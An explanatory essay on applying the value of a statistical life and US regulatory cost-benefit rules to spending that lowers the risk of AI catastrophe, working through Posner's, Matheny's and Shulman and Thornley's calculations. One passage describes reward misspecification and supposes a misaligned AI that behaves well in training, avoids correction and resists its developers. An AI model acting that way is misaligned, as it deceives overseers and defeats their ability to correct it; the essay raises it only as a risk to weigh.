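# Government cost-benefit analysis of preventing AI catastrophe using the value of a statistical life

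## How governments put a price on reducing the risk of death

Cost-benefit analysis is a method of judging a policy by comparing its total expected gains and losses in money. Governments use it to decide how strict to make rules on car safety, drinking water and air pollution. The largest gain from such rules is usually that fewer people die early, so officials need a price, called the value of a statistical life (VSL), for small reductions in the risk of death.

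Some writers now apply the same arithmetic to the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) kills a large part of humanity. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government action against AI disasters, nuclear wars and engineered pandemics, even if future generations do not matter. Their case is appealing partly because governments already use cost-benefit analysis. How much this strengthens the case depends on what the VSL measures and which government decisions have to pass a cost-benefit test.

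### What the number means

Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard, and that each would pay $100 to be rid of it. Economists call that $100 a person's willingness to pay: the most he or she would give up to obtain a benefit. Together the group would pay $10 million. Without the measure, one of them would die on average, so the $10 million prevents one expected death. The same figure comes from dividing one person's payment by the cut in that person's risk:

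VSL = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

The life is "statistical" because nobody knows whose death the measure prevents. The number of statistical lives saved is the reduction in each person's risk of death multiplied by the number of people who face that risk. In the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, a 2010 guide for the US Congress, a rule that cuts the yearly risk of death by one in a million for a million people saves one statistical life. A rule that cuts it by 1 in 100,000 for 500,000 people saves five.

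The $10 million reflects how people in the group trade $100 against a very small chance of dying. It does not measure what any of their lives is worth, the sum for which any of them would agree to die, or what they would pay to escape certain death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tells the public that it puts no dollar value on individual lives and estimates only what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and rules, also warns analysts that the VSL does not apply to an identifiable person or to "very large reductions in individual risks", in guidance quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

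Analysts who apply one value of a statistical life to many different hazards have to assume that willingness to pay rises in proportion to the risk. The US Department of Transportation explicitly makes this assumption for low-probability risks, such as a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of dying in a car crash. Under this assumption, a person who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk and $1 million to remove a one-in-ten risk. Most people do not have $1 million, so willingness to pay stops rising in proportion somewhere between the last two risks. Shulman and Thornley put an American's average risk of dying in an AI disaster, nuclear war or engineered pandemic at about 1% over the next decade. That is roughly ten in 10,000 a year, which is ten times the department's example but far below one in ten.

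### How economists measure it

Much of the evidence comes from wages. Suppose two jobs are identical except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of death and pays $1,000 more a year. Ten thousand workers in the riskier job together earn an extra $10 million a year, and on average one of them dies each year from the extra risk, so the VSL is again $10 million. Real jobs differ in other ways too, so researchers compare earnings across many occupations and try to separate the premium for danger from everything else that affects pay.

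Researchers can never fully separate the wage premium for risk of death from other influences on pay. Dangerous work is often also dirty, noisy or exhausting, and if part of the premium compensates for that, the VSL comes out too high. People who mind danger less than average may be more likely to take dangerous jobs, which lowers the estimate. Workers may not know the risks they run. Employers with few local competitors can also hold wages below the competitive level, and the Cato Institute (2023) reported that the Biden White House wanted agencies to consider whether such market power biases the VSL. A premium for accidents at work may also differ from what people would pay to avoid other kinds of death. OMB tells agencies that figures from occupational risks may not suit environmental hazards, and that they should explain any adjustment they make.

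The other method is a survey in which researchers describe a risk and ask people what they would pay to reduce it. Surveys can cover any hazard, including one that has never occurred, which wage studies cannot. But respondents don't actually pay, and most people have little feel for tiny probabilities. Respondents often offer about the same amount for a larger reduction in risk as for a smaller one. If someone would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death and also $100 to remove a 2-in-100,000 risk, the first answer implies a VSL of $10 million and the second implies $5 million.

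Neither wage studies nor surveys are well suited to valuing a lower risk of AI catastrophe. Wage studies are based on real decisions about workplace risks, which are a different kind of hazard. Researchers can describe an AI catastrophe in a survey, but the respondents have never had to pay to avoid one. Estimates vary widely even for ordinary risks. When OMB reviewed the literature in 2003, it found that most were between $1 million and $10 million. In 2009, the Department of Transportation used $6.0 million and EPA used nearly $7.9 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. Agencies use higher figures today.

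### From Schelling to federal regulation

Analysts once commonly valued a death by adding up the person's lost future earnings. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed a different measure in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968). He observed that strangers will send money for a six-year-old girl who needs an operation to live until Christmas, but hardly anyone will give to stop a slow decline in Massachusetts hospitals, although that decline also means more preventable deaths. For deaths of the second kind, he proposed looking at what people would pay to lower their own chance of dying, and he saw no reason to expect that amount to match their future earnings.

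Banzhaf (2014), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life*, credits Schelling with coining the term and with the decisive shift from valuing lives to valuing risks of death, but traces the problem back some twenty years earlier to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked for the US Air Force. In 1949 the Air Force asked RAND to design a first strike on the Soviet Union. RAND's analysts compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers and recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. According to Banzhaf, they gave the crews' lives a weight of zero because they saw no way to quantify them. Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious, and RAND's economists began to work on how to value things that have no market price. The episode is a fair reply to the complaint that pricing the risk of death is callous,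 because leaving that risk unpriced meant the analysis treated the crews' lives as worthless.

Cost-benefit analysis entered US regulation through inflation policy. In the 1970s the Ford administration required agencies to write an "inflation impact statement" for major rules. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, the Office of Management and Budget decided that the best way to judge a rule's effect on inflation was to compare its costs and benefits with those of the alternatives. President Carter expanded the programme, and in 1981 President Reagan made cost-benefit analysis a general requirement for major rules. President Clinton replaced Reagan's order with *Executive Order 12866* (1993), which remains the main legal basis for the practice.

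### What the test binds

Under the Clinton order, an agency that wants to issue a "significant" rule must assess its costs and benefits. It sends the assessment, with both the proposed and the final rule, to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of OMB that reviews rules before they take effect. Rules with a large effect on the economy need a fuller analysis, with numbers where feasible and a comparison with alternatives. President Biden raised the threshold for these rules from $100 million a year to $200 million in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024). President Trump has since revoked Biden's order (Economic Policy Institute, *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*).

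An agency may adopt a rule only if it makes a reasoned case that the benefits justify the costs. President Obama restated this standard in an order in the Federal Register (2011), noting that some benefits and costs are hard to quantify. The Congressional Research Service describes the analysis as one of several inputs to the decision, alongside the statute's requirements and the administration's priorities. The duty to do this analysis begins only when an agency proposes a rule, so an agency that does nothing about a hazard, including AI, does not have to give OIRA an analysis of the consequences of its inaction.

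The White House's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) requires an agency to identify at least ten regulations to repeal for each new one it issues, and to offset the new rule's costs by removing old rules. The offset requirement counts costs but not benefits, so an AI safety rule could easily pass a cost-benefit test and still be held up. Regulations that concern a national security or homeland security function are exempt, which gives officials a reason to classify AI rules that way. Agencies can also stop putting a price on health altogether. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reported that EPA would stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets air pollution limits.

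The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publishes separate instructions for regulations and for programmes. Circular A-4, issued in 2003, covers regulations. The Biden administration rewrote it in 2023, partly to lower the discount rates, and in 2025 Trump ordered OMB to reinstate the original. Circular A-94 covers federal programmes, such as a research effort or a public works project. Its formal scope also includes regulations, but A-4 is the detailed guide for those. OMB's director revoked the 2023 version of A-94 and restored the 1992 text in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025).

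The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992) recommends judging a programme by its net present value, which is its discounted benefits minus its discounted costs, and advises that programmes with a negative result "should generally be avoided". Agencies must follow the circular in analyses they send to OMB to support budget and legislative proposals, but it is only a suggestion for their internal planning. When an agency can't put a dollar value on the benefits, which OMB notes is often the case with defence systems, it may instead look for the cheapest way to reach a given goal. A programme against AI catastrophe could easily be analysed this way, without using a VSL.

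A-94 applies to the executive branch, so Congress can appropriate ten billion dollars for AI safety, or nothing, without a cost-benefit test. Congress can also overrule the method where agencies do use it. In one 2003 analysis of an air pollution plan, EPA valued the statistical lives of older people 37% below those of younger people, which cut the plan's estimated benefits by more than $13 billion a year. EPA dropped this "senior death discount" after protests, and Congress then barred the use of federal funds for analyses that adjust for age. Congress acted first on rail safety, requiring automatic train-control systems by statute in 2008 after several fatal accidents. The railway regulator priced the expected reduction in deaths, at $6 million per statistical life, only when it wrote the detailed rule.

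Regulation also draws more public attention than spending does. OMB received 4,492 comments on its draft of A-4, the circular on regulation, and 50 on its draft of A-94, the circular on spending. *Guidance Is Not Enough*, a commentary on the revision, suggests that this is because regulations impose direct costs on companies, which fight back, while the costs of federal spending are harder to see. The argument that governments should treat AI risk by "their own method" is therefore strongest for rules, such as a requirement that developers test their models before release. For budgets, it is closer to a proposal that Congress start using cost-benefit analysis to decide spending, which it has never agreed to do.

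### What an AI catastrophe is

Here, an AI catastrophe is an event in which advanced AI causes the death of a large share of humanity. Shulman and Thornley count events that kill at least five billion people. Others mean human extinction, or an "existential catastrophe", which destroys humanity's long-term potential but need not kill everyone. Shulman and Thornley worry most about misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers train AI systems by rewarding some outputs over others, and the reward often fails to capture what they want. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the model kept heading right. A far more capable system with a wrong goal would have reason to behave well in training, to avoid being corrected, and to resist its developers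 once they could no longer stop it. Competition adds to the danger, because companies and nations in a race may cut corners, and the developer that most underestimates the risk is the most likely to go ahead. People also fear deliberate misuse, such as someone using an AI system to help design a pathogen. Shulman and Thornley list engineered pandemics as a separate hazard, so an analyst who adds up the risks has to avoid counting such a case twice.

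### The inputs

To put a value on a policy that makes such an event less likely, an analyst needs:

- a VSL that suits a risk which everyone faces at once;
- a decision about standing, that is, whose gains and losses count: citizens only, or also foreigners and people not yet born;
- a decision on whether to add a catastrophe premium, an extra weight for deaths that happen together;
- a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the analyst marks down future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones;
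- the probability of catastrophe if the government does nothing new;
- the effectiveness of spending, meaning how far an extra dollar lowers that probability, in percentage points (a fall from 1% to 0.9% is 0.1 percentage points). Where nobody can estimate this, agencies sometimes turn to break-even analysis and work out how large the reduction would have to be for the policy to pay for itself;
- the costs, which include any benefits of AI that the policy delays as well as the money the government spends.

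## Calculating how much a cut in catastrophic risk is worth

An analyst who has a figure for each input multiplies them together:

Benefit = fall in probability × share of people killed × population × VSL × discount factor

The first three terms give the number of statistical lives the policy saves, and the VSL converts that number into money. The discount factor, a number between zero and one, reduces the value of benefits that arrive in later years. At a discount rate of 7%, the factor for a benefit ten years away is 1 ÷ 1.07¹⁰, or about 0.51.

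Suppose a policy lowers by one in a million the chance that all 340 million Americans die this year. It saves 340 statistical lives, and at $10 million each the benefit is $3.4 billion:

(1/1,000,000) × 1 × 340 million × $10 million × 1 = $3.4 billion

That is $10 for each American. If the policy costs $1 billion it passes, and if it costs $5 billion it fails.

An error in any term carries over in full to the answer, and some terms are more uncertain than others. The main VSLs three US agencies used for 2021 were all between $11.8 million and $12.2 million. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* gives a very rough range of $1.1 billion to $3.5 trillion for the yearly cost of lowering the probability of human extinction by 0.01%. The top of that range is about 3,000 times the bottom. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, acknowledged in the Treasury's *The economics of human extinction*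 (2026) that such uncertainty makes the method harder to apply. He argued that governments should still use it, because they would otherwise have no disciplined way to weigh so large a loss.

### Posner and Matheny

Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and law professor, applied cost-benefit analysis to the risk of human extinction in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He examined asteroids, bioterrorism, climate change and the remote chance that a particle collider could set off a chain reaction and destroy the Earth. He set aside superintelligent machines because he judged that building them would take decades of further science.

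Posner often ran the calculation backwards, which he called "inverse cost-benefit analysis". He divided a government's yearly spending on a hazard by the loss if the hazard struck, giving the yearly probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. If scientists think the event is much more likely than that, the government is probably spending too little. Reason reported an example from a talk Posner gave about the book. Posner priced a plague that kills 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion (a thousand trillion), counting $7 million per life and $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to avoid such an attack, which would be the right amount if the yearly probability were 1 in 500,000. The spending and the expected loss must cover the same period. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*,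 wrote that the yearly cost of protection against tsunamis must be compared with the expected loss in one year, not the total.

Posner's asteroid figures are stranger, because they make killing a quarter of humanity five times as costly as killing everyone. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of his book, sets them out. For an asteroid ten kilometres across, Posner took six billion deaths, doubled that number to allow for future people who would never live, and multiplied by $50,000 a life to get $600 trillion. For a two-kilometre asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people, he used $2 million a life and got $3 quadrillion.

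Posner cut the value of a life by a factor of 100 for probabilities of death below one in a million, arguing that people tend to ignore such small risks. Parson found this unpersuasive because people often overestimate small risks that they dread or cannot control. He added that standard models of choice give the same value of a statistical life for all risks below about one in 1,000.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a paper on AI systems escaping human control, still uses Posner's $50,000 figure. It applies the figure to a scenario in which an AI kills everyone with biological weapons, then averages the result with the world's total wealth to get $543.5 trillion. But Posner meant the figure for probabilities below one in a million. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, puts the existential risk from AI at 10% over the next century, or roughly 1,000 in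 a million each year. If that estimate is right, an analyst following Posner's rule would use an ordinary VSL.

Parson also found a flaw in the backwards method. It compares spending with the whole expected loss, although spending usually removes only part of the risk. Suppose that raising spending by 1% lowers the probability of disaster by *a*%. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, and this happens when

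spending = *a* × probability × loss

Posner's method gives this answer only if *a* equals one. If *a* is 0.1, the government should spend a tenth of the expected loss. If nothing would lower the risk, *a* is zero and the government should spend nothing, however terrible the disaster. This is why the formula at the start of this section uses the fall in probability rather than the probability itself.

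The collider case resembles AI in that the obvious way to reduce the danger is to restrict the technology. Posner estimated that, leaving the danger aside, a collider was worth $400 million more than it cost. He then put the chance that it destroys the Earth at one in ten million a year. Multiplying that chance by a loss of $600 trillion gives an expected loss of $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years of operation at a 3% discount rate. The collider's net value is then about minus $100 million. But a team at CERN, the European physics laboratory, had put the upper limit at one in 500 million a year. Using that figure reduces the expected loss over the ten years to about $10 million and leaves the collider with a net value of about $390 million. Parson concluded that people would mostly use numbers this flexible to justify decisions they had already made on other grounds.

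Three years after Posner's book, Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) estimated that a programme to prevent asteroid impacts large enough to end humanity would cost about $2.50 per expected life-year saved, assuming it could halve the chance of such an impact this century. That figure depends on counting people not yet born, and Shulman and Thornley object to comparing such results with the thresholds governments use for present people. According to RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020), Matheny also concluded that ordinary VSLs would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity were going to die out within a generation. This is plausible as a measure of the total expected loss. Parson's review puts the expected deaths from asteroids of all sizes at 1,000 to 10,000 a year, or $5 billion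 to $50 billion at $5 million per death. A defence programme would be worth that much only if it removed the whole risk.

In *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, Tseng, Chen and Hwang (2025) still use Matheny's assumption that a programme halves the risk, and they estimate the value of halving all catastrophic risks that do not come from nature. Such a calculation can give a government an estimate of what a cut would be worth, but it does not establish whether anyone knows how to achieve it.

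Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, updated Matheny's work with figures for a real programme. Astronomers had spent about $600 million on finding large asteroids. Before the search, the chance of an asteroid one to ten kilometres wide hitting Earth within a century was about 1 in 5,000, and such an impact might kill 1.9 billion people. Newberry assumed that early warning gives a 1-in-20 chance of averting those deaths. On that assumption, the programme saves 19,000 statistical lives worldwide, at about $31,600 each. The 1 in 20 is only a placeholder, but the conclusion hardly depends on it, because with a VSL of $9 million the programme would pay for itself even if the true figure were 1 in 5,700.

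### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

In their chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), Shulman and Thornley leave out most of what made the earlier results easy to dismiss. They count only American deaths and use the Department of Transportation's VSL for road safety.

They propose a ten-year package of measures against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, and diplomacy to reduce the danger of nuclear war. For AI, it includes research on how to make systems do what people intend and on how neural networks work inside, along with work on rules and institutions. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion in total and to lower the probability of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage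 points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

The world will have fewer than nine billion people during that time, so a global catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of them. If Americans are as exposed as everyone else, cutting the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 statistical lives. At $7 million each, the lowest figure in the department's range, they are worth $1.27 trillion.

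Shulman and Thornley then discount this sum as severely as they can. They use 7%, the highest rate in the federal guidance they follow, and assume that the government pays everything at the start while the whole benefit arrives after ten years:

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The benefit exceeds the $400 billion cost by about 60%. Americans already alive in 2025 would gain roughly 80% of the years of life saved, and their share alone is worth $517 billion.

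The paper describes these inputs as too cautious. Its preferred estimate of the fall in risk is 0.5 percentage points, and its preferred inputs include the department's main VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate. With these inputs, the benefit rises to $8.05 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

Shulman and Thornley also check their $646 billion result against a measure from health economics, the value of a year of healthy life. American researchers often cite a limit of $50,000 per year of healthy life to judge medical treatments. That limit dates from the mid-1990s, and Shulman and Thornley calculate that inflation and economic growth alone would bring it above $100,000. At $100,000, the package is worth $412 billion. This is less than $646 billion because the average American has about 44 years left to live, which makes a life worth about $4.4 million.

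| Calculation | Fall in risk | Value used | Discount rate | Benefit | Benefit-cost ratio at $400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.1 points | $7 million per life | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| Preferred | 0.5 points | $11.8 million per life | 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |
| Healthy-life check | 0.1 points | $100,000 per year | 7% | $412 billion | 1.03 |

At the old limit of $50,000 per year, the benefit would be $206 billion and the package would fail the cost-benefit test, although the authors believe many of its individual measures would still pass.

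### How firm the 0.1 points is

The preferred estimate of the benefit is about 12 times the cautious one. The higher VSL multiplies the benefit by 1.7, the lower discount rate by about 1.5, and the larger cut in risk (0.5 percentage points instead of 0.1) by five. Agencies have published guidance on the VSL and the discount rate, but the size of the cut in risk is the authors' own judgement.

Shulman and Thornley support their estimate of a 0.1-percentage-point fall in risk with a thought experiment. They imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours in 2025, which differ only in the things we are unsure about. If the evidence gives a Democrat a 55% chance of being the next president, then a Democrat is the next president in 55% of the worlds. They claim that their package would prevent a global catastrophe within the decade in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds. They call this a low bar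 and say that a full defence would need more detail than a chapter can hold. The thought experiment explains what a fall of 0.1 percentage points means, but it is not evidence that the package would cause one, because a reader who doubts that figure will doubt the one in 1,000 for the same reasons.

The paper uses Ord's figures to estimate a combined probability of about 1.85% for a global catastrophe from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI over the decade. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove about one-twentieth of that risk, and a cut of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter. The larger cut is a lot to expect from measures that consist mainly of pandemic preparedness.

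Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, similarly assumed that $250 billion of spending would reduce ordinary biological incidents and disasters by 20%, but the risk of human extinction by only 1%. If $400 billion reduced all three of Shulman and Thornley's hazards at the rate assumed for extinction, the total risk would fall by about 0.03 percentage points. The benefit would be roughly $190 billion, less than half the cost. The 1% may be too pessimistic here, because extinction is more extreme than five billion deaths. Still, the package needs a fall of about 0.06 percentage points to break even on the cautious inputs, so it would cost more than it is worth under an assumption that other researchers have found reasonable.

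### What the package result says about AI

The paper's itemised costs add up to $319.6 billion, before generous rounding up. About $300 billion is for preventing pandemics: $176.4 billion to extend the Biden administration's proposed spending over ten years, $122.4 billion for the wastewater network and $0.8 billion to strengthen the treaty against biological weapons. Up to $10 billion goes to nuclear measures, and up to another $10 billion to AI safety and governance. AI therefore accounts for about 3% of the cost, although it accounts for more than half of the risk on Ord's figures.

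Preventing pandemics like Covid-19 would be enough on its own to justify the pandemic measures. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the yearly risk is about 1%. Cutting it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. Most of the package can therefore pass a cost-benefit test without an estimate of the probability of an event that kills five billion people. AI spending can't be justified in the same way, because no AI disaster on the scale of Covid-19 has happened and so there is no past frequency from which to estimate the risk.

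The $646 billion is the total for the whole package, so it doesn't show whether each component is worth its cost. Suppose the pandemic measures lower the risk by 0.099 points and the AI work lowers it by 0.001. The pandemic measures are then worth about $640 billion, well above their cost, but the AI work is worth $6.5 billion and costs $10 billion. If the pandemic measures instead lower the risk by 0.04 points and the AI work by 0.06, the AI work is worth $388 billion, almost 40 times its cost, while the pandemic measures cost more than their $258 billion benefit from preventing global catastrophes. In both cases the package lowers the risk by 0.1 points and passes the cost-benefit test by the same margin.

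Testing each part separately is difficult because some measures make others less useful. Shulman and Thornley give a hypothetical example in which there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability and the wastewater network would halve the second, so either measure alone would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points. But once the network is running, safer research lowers the risk by only another 0.25 points. An analyst who credits each measure with 0.5 points would conclude that the two together eliminate the risk, when they actually reduce it by 0.75 points.

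It is sensible to judge each measure in a package by how much the package would lose without it. For example, the University of Virginia's Darden business school describes a study of two ways to find dangerous asteroids sooner. Using a new telescope in Chile for the search is worthwhile if a life is worth more than $1.18 million, but adding a satellite is worthwhile only above $3 million. At $2 million a life, only the telescope is worthwhile, yet the two together could still pass if the telescope's net benefit exceeded the satellite's net loss.

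Reducing one hazard can also change the value of measures against unrelated hazards. The American Economic Association gives the example of a society that eliminates the threat of catastrophic climate change while considering an asteroid defence. The defence would work as well as before, but people would be willing to pay somewhat less for it because they face less danger overall. By the same reasoning, the value of AI safety work depends partly on what governments do about pandemics and nuclear war.

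### The break-even point for AI spending

Shulman and Thornley do not estimate how far the AI part of their package would lower the risk. Their figures do make it possible to work out how far it would have to. On the cautious inputs, a fall of 0.1 points is worth $646 billion. To be worth $10 billion, the fall must be

($10 billion ÷ $646 billion) × 0.1 points = 0.00155 points

This is about 1 in 65,000, so in the thought experiment the AI programme would have to prevent a global catastrophe in one of every 65,000 worlds. The average American would pay about $30 to reduce their risk of dying in such a catastrophe ten years from now by roughly 1 in 117,000.

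The required cut is small compared with most published estimates of the danger. If Ord's 10% over a century is spread evenly, the risk from AI is about 1% per decade, and the programme has to remove about 1/680 of that risk. Ord's figure covers existential catastrophes, some of which might not kill five billion people, but Shulman and Thornley treat the two kinds of catastrophe as the same. If the true risk is a hundred times lower, the programme would have to remove about 15% of it.

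The choice of inputs moves the threshold less than one might expect. It drops to about 1 in 160,000 with the paper's preferred VSL and discount rate, and rises to about 1 in 41,000 at $100,000 per year of healthy life. At Posner's $50,000 a life, however, the programme would have to cut the risk by 1 in 460, about a fifth of Ord's figure for the decade, and many people who accept the original calculation would hesitate.

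Even a low threshold has to be met, and Parson's point about risks that nobody can reduce applies here. If developers ignore the methods that safety research produces, or if the decisive work would have happened anyway, the fall in risk could be zero, and $10 billion would be too much. That sum is a rough ceiling. The paper says that AI safety and governance "might cost up to $10 billion" but does not list what the money would buy.

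Like the larger package, the $10 billion programme can pass a cost-benefit test overall and still include wasteful spending. Each billion is worth spending only if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 650,000. If the first $2 billion paid for all the useful research and lowered the risk by 1 in 20,000, the programme as a whole would pass comfortably, but the government would have wasted the other $8 billion.

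## Choosing a value of a statistical life when everyone is at risk

Shulman and Thornley took their main VSL, $11.8 million, from the Department of Transportation's figure for 2021. The department has raised the figure every year since to keep up with prices and incomes. The latest table in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists $14.2 million for 2025. Shulman and Thornley's cautious value of $7 million was about 40% below the 2021 figure, and the same margin below the 2025 figure would give $8.5 million.

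The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses almost the same number. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) starts from a literature review that put the VSL between $4.2 million and $13.7 million in 2013, then adjusts for inflation and earnings. For risks in 2026, this gives a central value of $14.1 million, with a low of $6.6 million and a high of $21.5 million. Both departments rely largely on American wage studies and would share any bias in them, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent estimates would provide.

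The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026) put EPA's value of a statistical life at roughly $11.7 million. It gave no price year, so inflation may explain some of the gap between this figure and those of the other agencies. EPA usually reports a range of values around its central estimate.

The British government values preventing a road death at a little over £2 million, or about $3 million. Lower incomes explain only part of the difference from the American figure of $14 million. British income per head is roughly two-thirds of the American level, and reducing the American figure in proportion would still give more than $9 million. Most of the remaining gap comes from the method. The British figure is based on a survey of 167 people by Carthy, Chilton and colleagues (1999), who asked what people would pay to avoid a non-fatal injury and then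 what risk of death they would accept to avoid the same injury. Combining the two answers gave about £1 million, which officials have since raised in line with national income.

The choice of VSL affects how much the $10 billion AI programme must reduce risk to justify its cost, but it does not decide the case for it. If the other cautious inputs stay the same, the programme has to cut the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 28,000 at the British figure, 1 in 61,000 at HHS's low value and 1 in 198,000 at HHS's high value.

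### Whether EPA still puts a price on avoided deaths

In 2026 EPA stopped applying its VSL to the deaths that used to dominate its analyses, though it has not abolished the VSL. In a January study of pollution limits for new gas turbines, EPA (2026) said it would no longer put a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, but would still count the tons of pollution. An agency spokeswoman said that EPA continues to consider health but will assign no dollar amount until further notice, according to WBHM's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*.

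EPA cited uncertainty, arguing that its earlier estimates gave the public a false sense of precision, especially when analysts applied one national average benefit to each ton of pollution, wherever it was emitted. It also argued that the health effects become harder to estimate as the air gets cleaner. Yet the same study gives the rule's costs in dollars, as net savings to industry of $34 million to $87 million over eight years at a 3% discount rate, and describes the harm from any extra pollution in words.

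In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) replied that EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that expert panels had repeatedly endorsed its methods. They also pointed out that the turbine study has only six lines on uncertainty about costs. Hubbell is defending methods he helped build, but the point about costs is strong, because if uncertainty is a reason to leave out benefits, it is also a reason to leave out costs.

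Leaving out benefits can reverse the result of a cost-benefit analysis. *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* (McDonald, 2026) found that the government's headline saving from ending greenhouse gas limits on vehicles left out all the benefits of those limits. For the later repeal of the power plant limits, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that the lost health benefits alone were worth more than double the savings EPA claimed.

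EPA still puts money values on health when it regulates drinking water. In May 2026 it proposed to withdraw limits on several PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Farella Braun + Martel's *EPA Announces Rulemaking to Rescind SDWA Drinking Water Limits for Certain PFAS* (2026) reported savings of $11.6 million a year against lost benefits of $6.7 million. Guignet's *Economic Comments Related to the Economic Analyses and Rule Text* (2026) criticised a companion proposal to delay other PFAS limits. Guignet, a former EPA economist advising environmental groups, argued that the agency had valued illness by what it costs rather than by what people would pay to avoid it, which makes the lost benefits look smaller.

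The change in air pollution policy is a bad precedent for anyone who wants an agency to put a dollar value on AI risk. Decades of studies of real populations link fine particles to early death. An agency that finds this evidence too uncertain to express in dollars is unlikely to accept an estimate of the chance that AI kills billions of people, so the benefit of preventing that event would be zero in the dollar comparison.

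### Income, age and dread

Richer people will pay more for safety, so agencies raise the VSL as incomes grow. HHS assumes an income elasticity of one, so a 1% rise in real income raises the VSL by 1%. With real earnings growing by 1.117% a year, HHS's central value rises from $14.1 million in 2026 to $15.6 million in 2035. Shulman and Thornley used a fixed VSL for a benefit that arrives after ten years, so this adjustment would raise their result by about 12%. If AI made incomes grow by 10% a year for a decade, the same rule would multiply the VSL by 2.6. The adjustment is slightly odd ethically, because it values future Americans above present ones for being richer, although agencies do not value rich Americans above poor ones today.

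Age matters a great deal for some policies and very little for a catastrophe that strikes everyone. A VSL gives the same weight to a child and to a person of 90. The alternative is to value each year of life. HHS divides its VSL by the remaining life expectancy of a 40-year-old, which is 40.7 years, or 23.1 years after discounting at 3%:

$14.1 million ÷ 23.1 = about $611,000 per year of life

HHS's *Updating Value per Statistical Life Estimates* (2021) tells analysts to test a constant value per year of healthy life when a rule mainly affects the very young or the very old. On this basis, preventing the death of someone with 70 years left is worth roughly $18 million, and for someone with ten years left it is worth roughly $5 million. In a catastrophe that kills people of all ages, the high and low values largely cancel. The average American has about 44 years left, slightly more than HHS's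 40-year-old, which raises the total, but discounting lowers it by removing most of the value of the distant years that the young stand to lose. The net change is likely to be a few per cent.

The value assigned to a year of healthy life matters much more than the victims' ages. Shulman and Thornley's healthy-life check uses $100,000 a year, which values an average American's remaining life at a third less than HHS's low VSL. HHS uses $726,000 for a year of healthy life at a 3% discount rate. The package passes the check only narrowly because the check uses a threshold designed for medical treatments. It would pass far more easily at the value HHS uses for regulation.

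Some officials have tried to give children a higher VSL. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, told its analysts to test a VSL for minors at twice the adult figure, or about $26 million. The commission withdrew that instruction in the Federal Register (2026), objecting that the doubling relied on only four surveys, with samples such as parents in Milan and Orlando, and that the value would halve on a person's 18th birthday. Minors make up a little over a fifth of the US population, so doubling their VSL would raise the value of preventing an AI catastrophe by about the same proportion. Applying EPA's abandoned 37% reduction to everyone over 65 would lower that value by around 7%.

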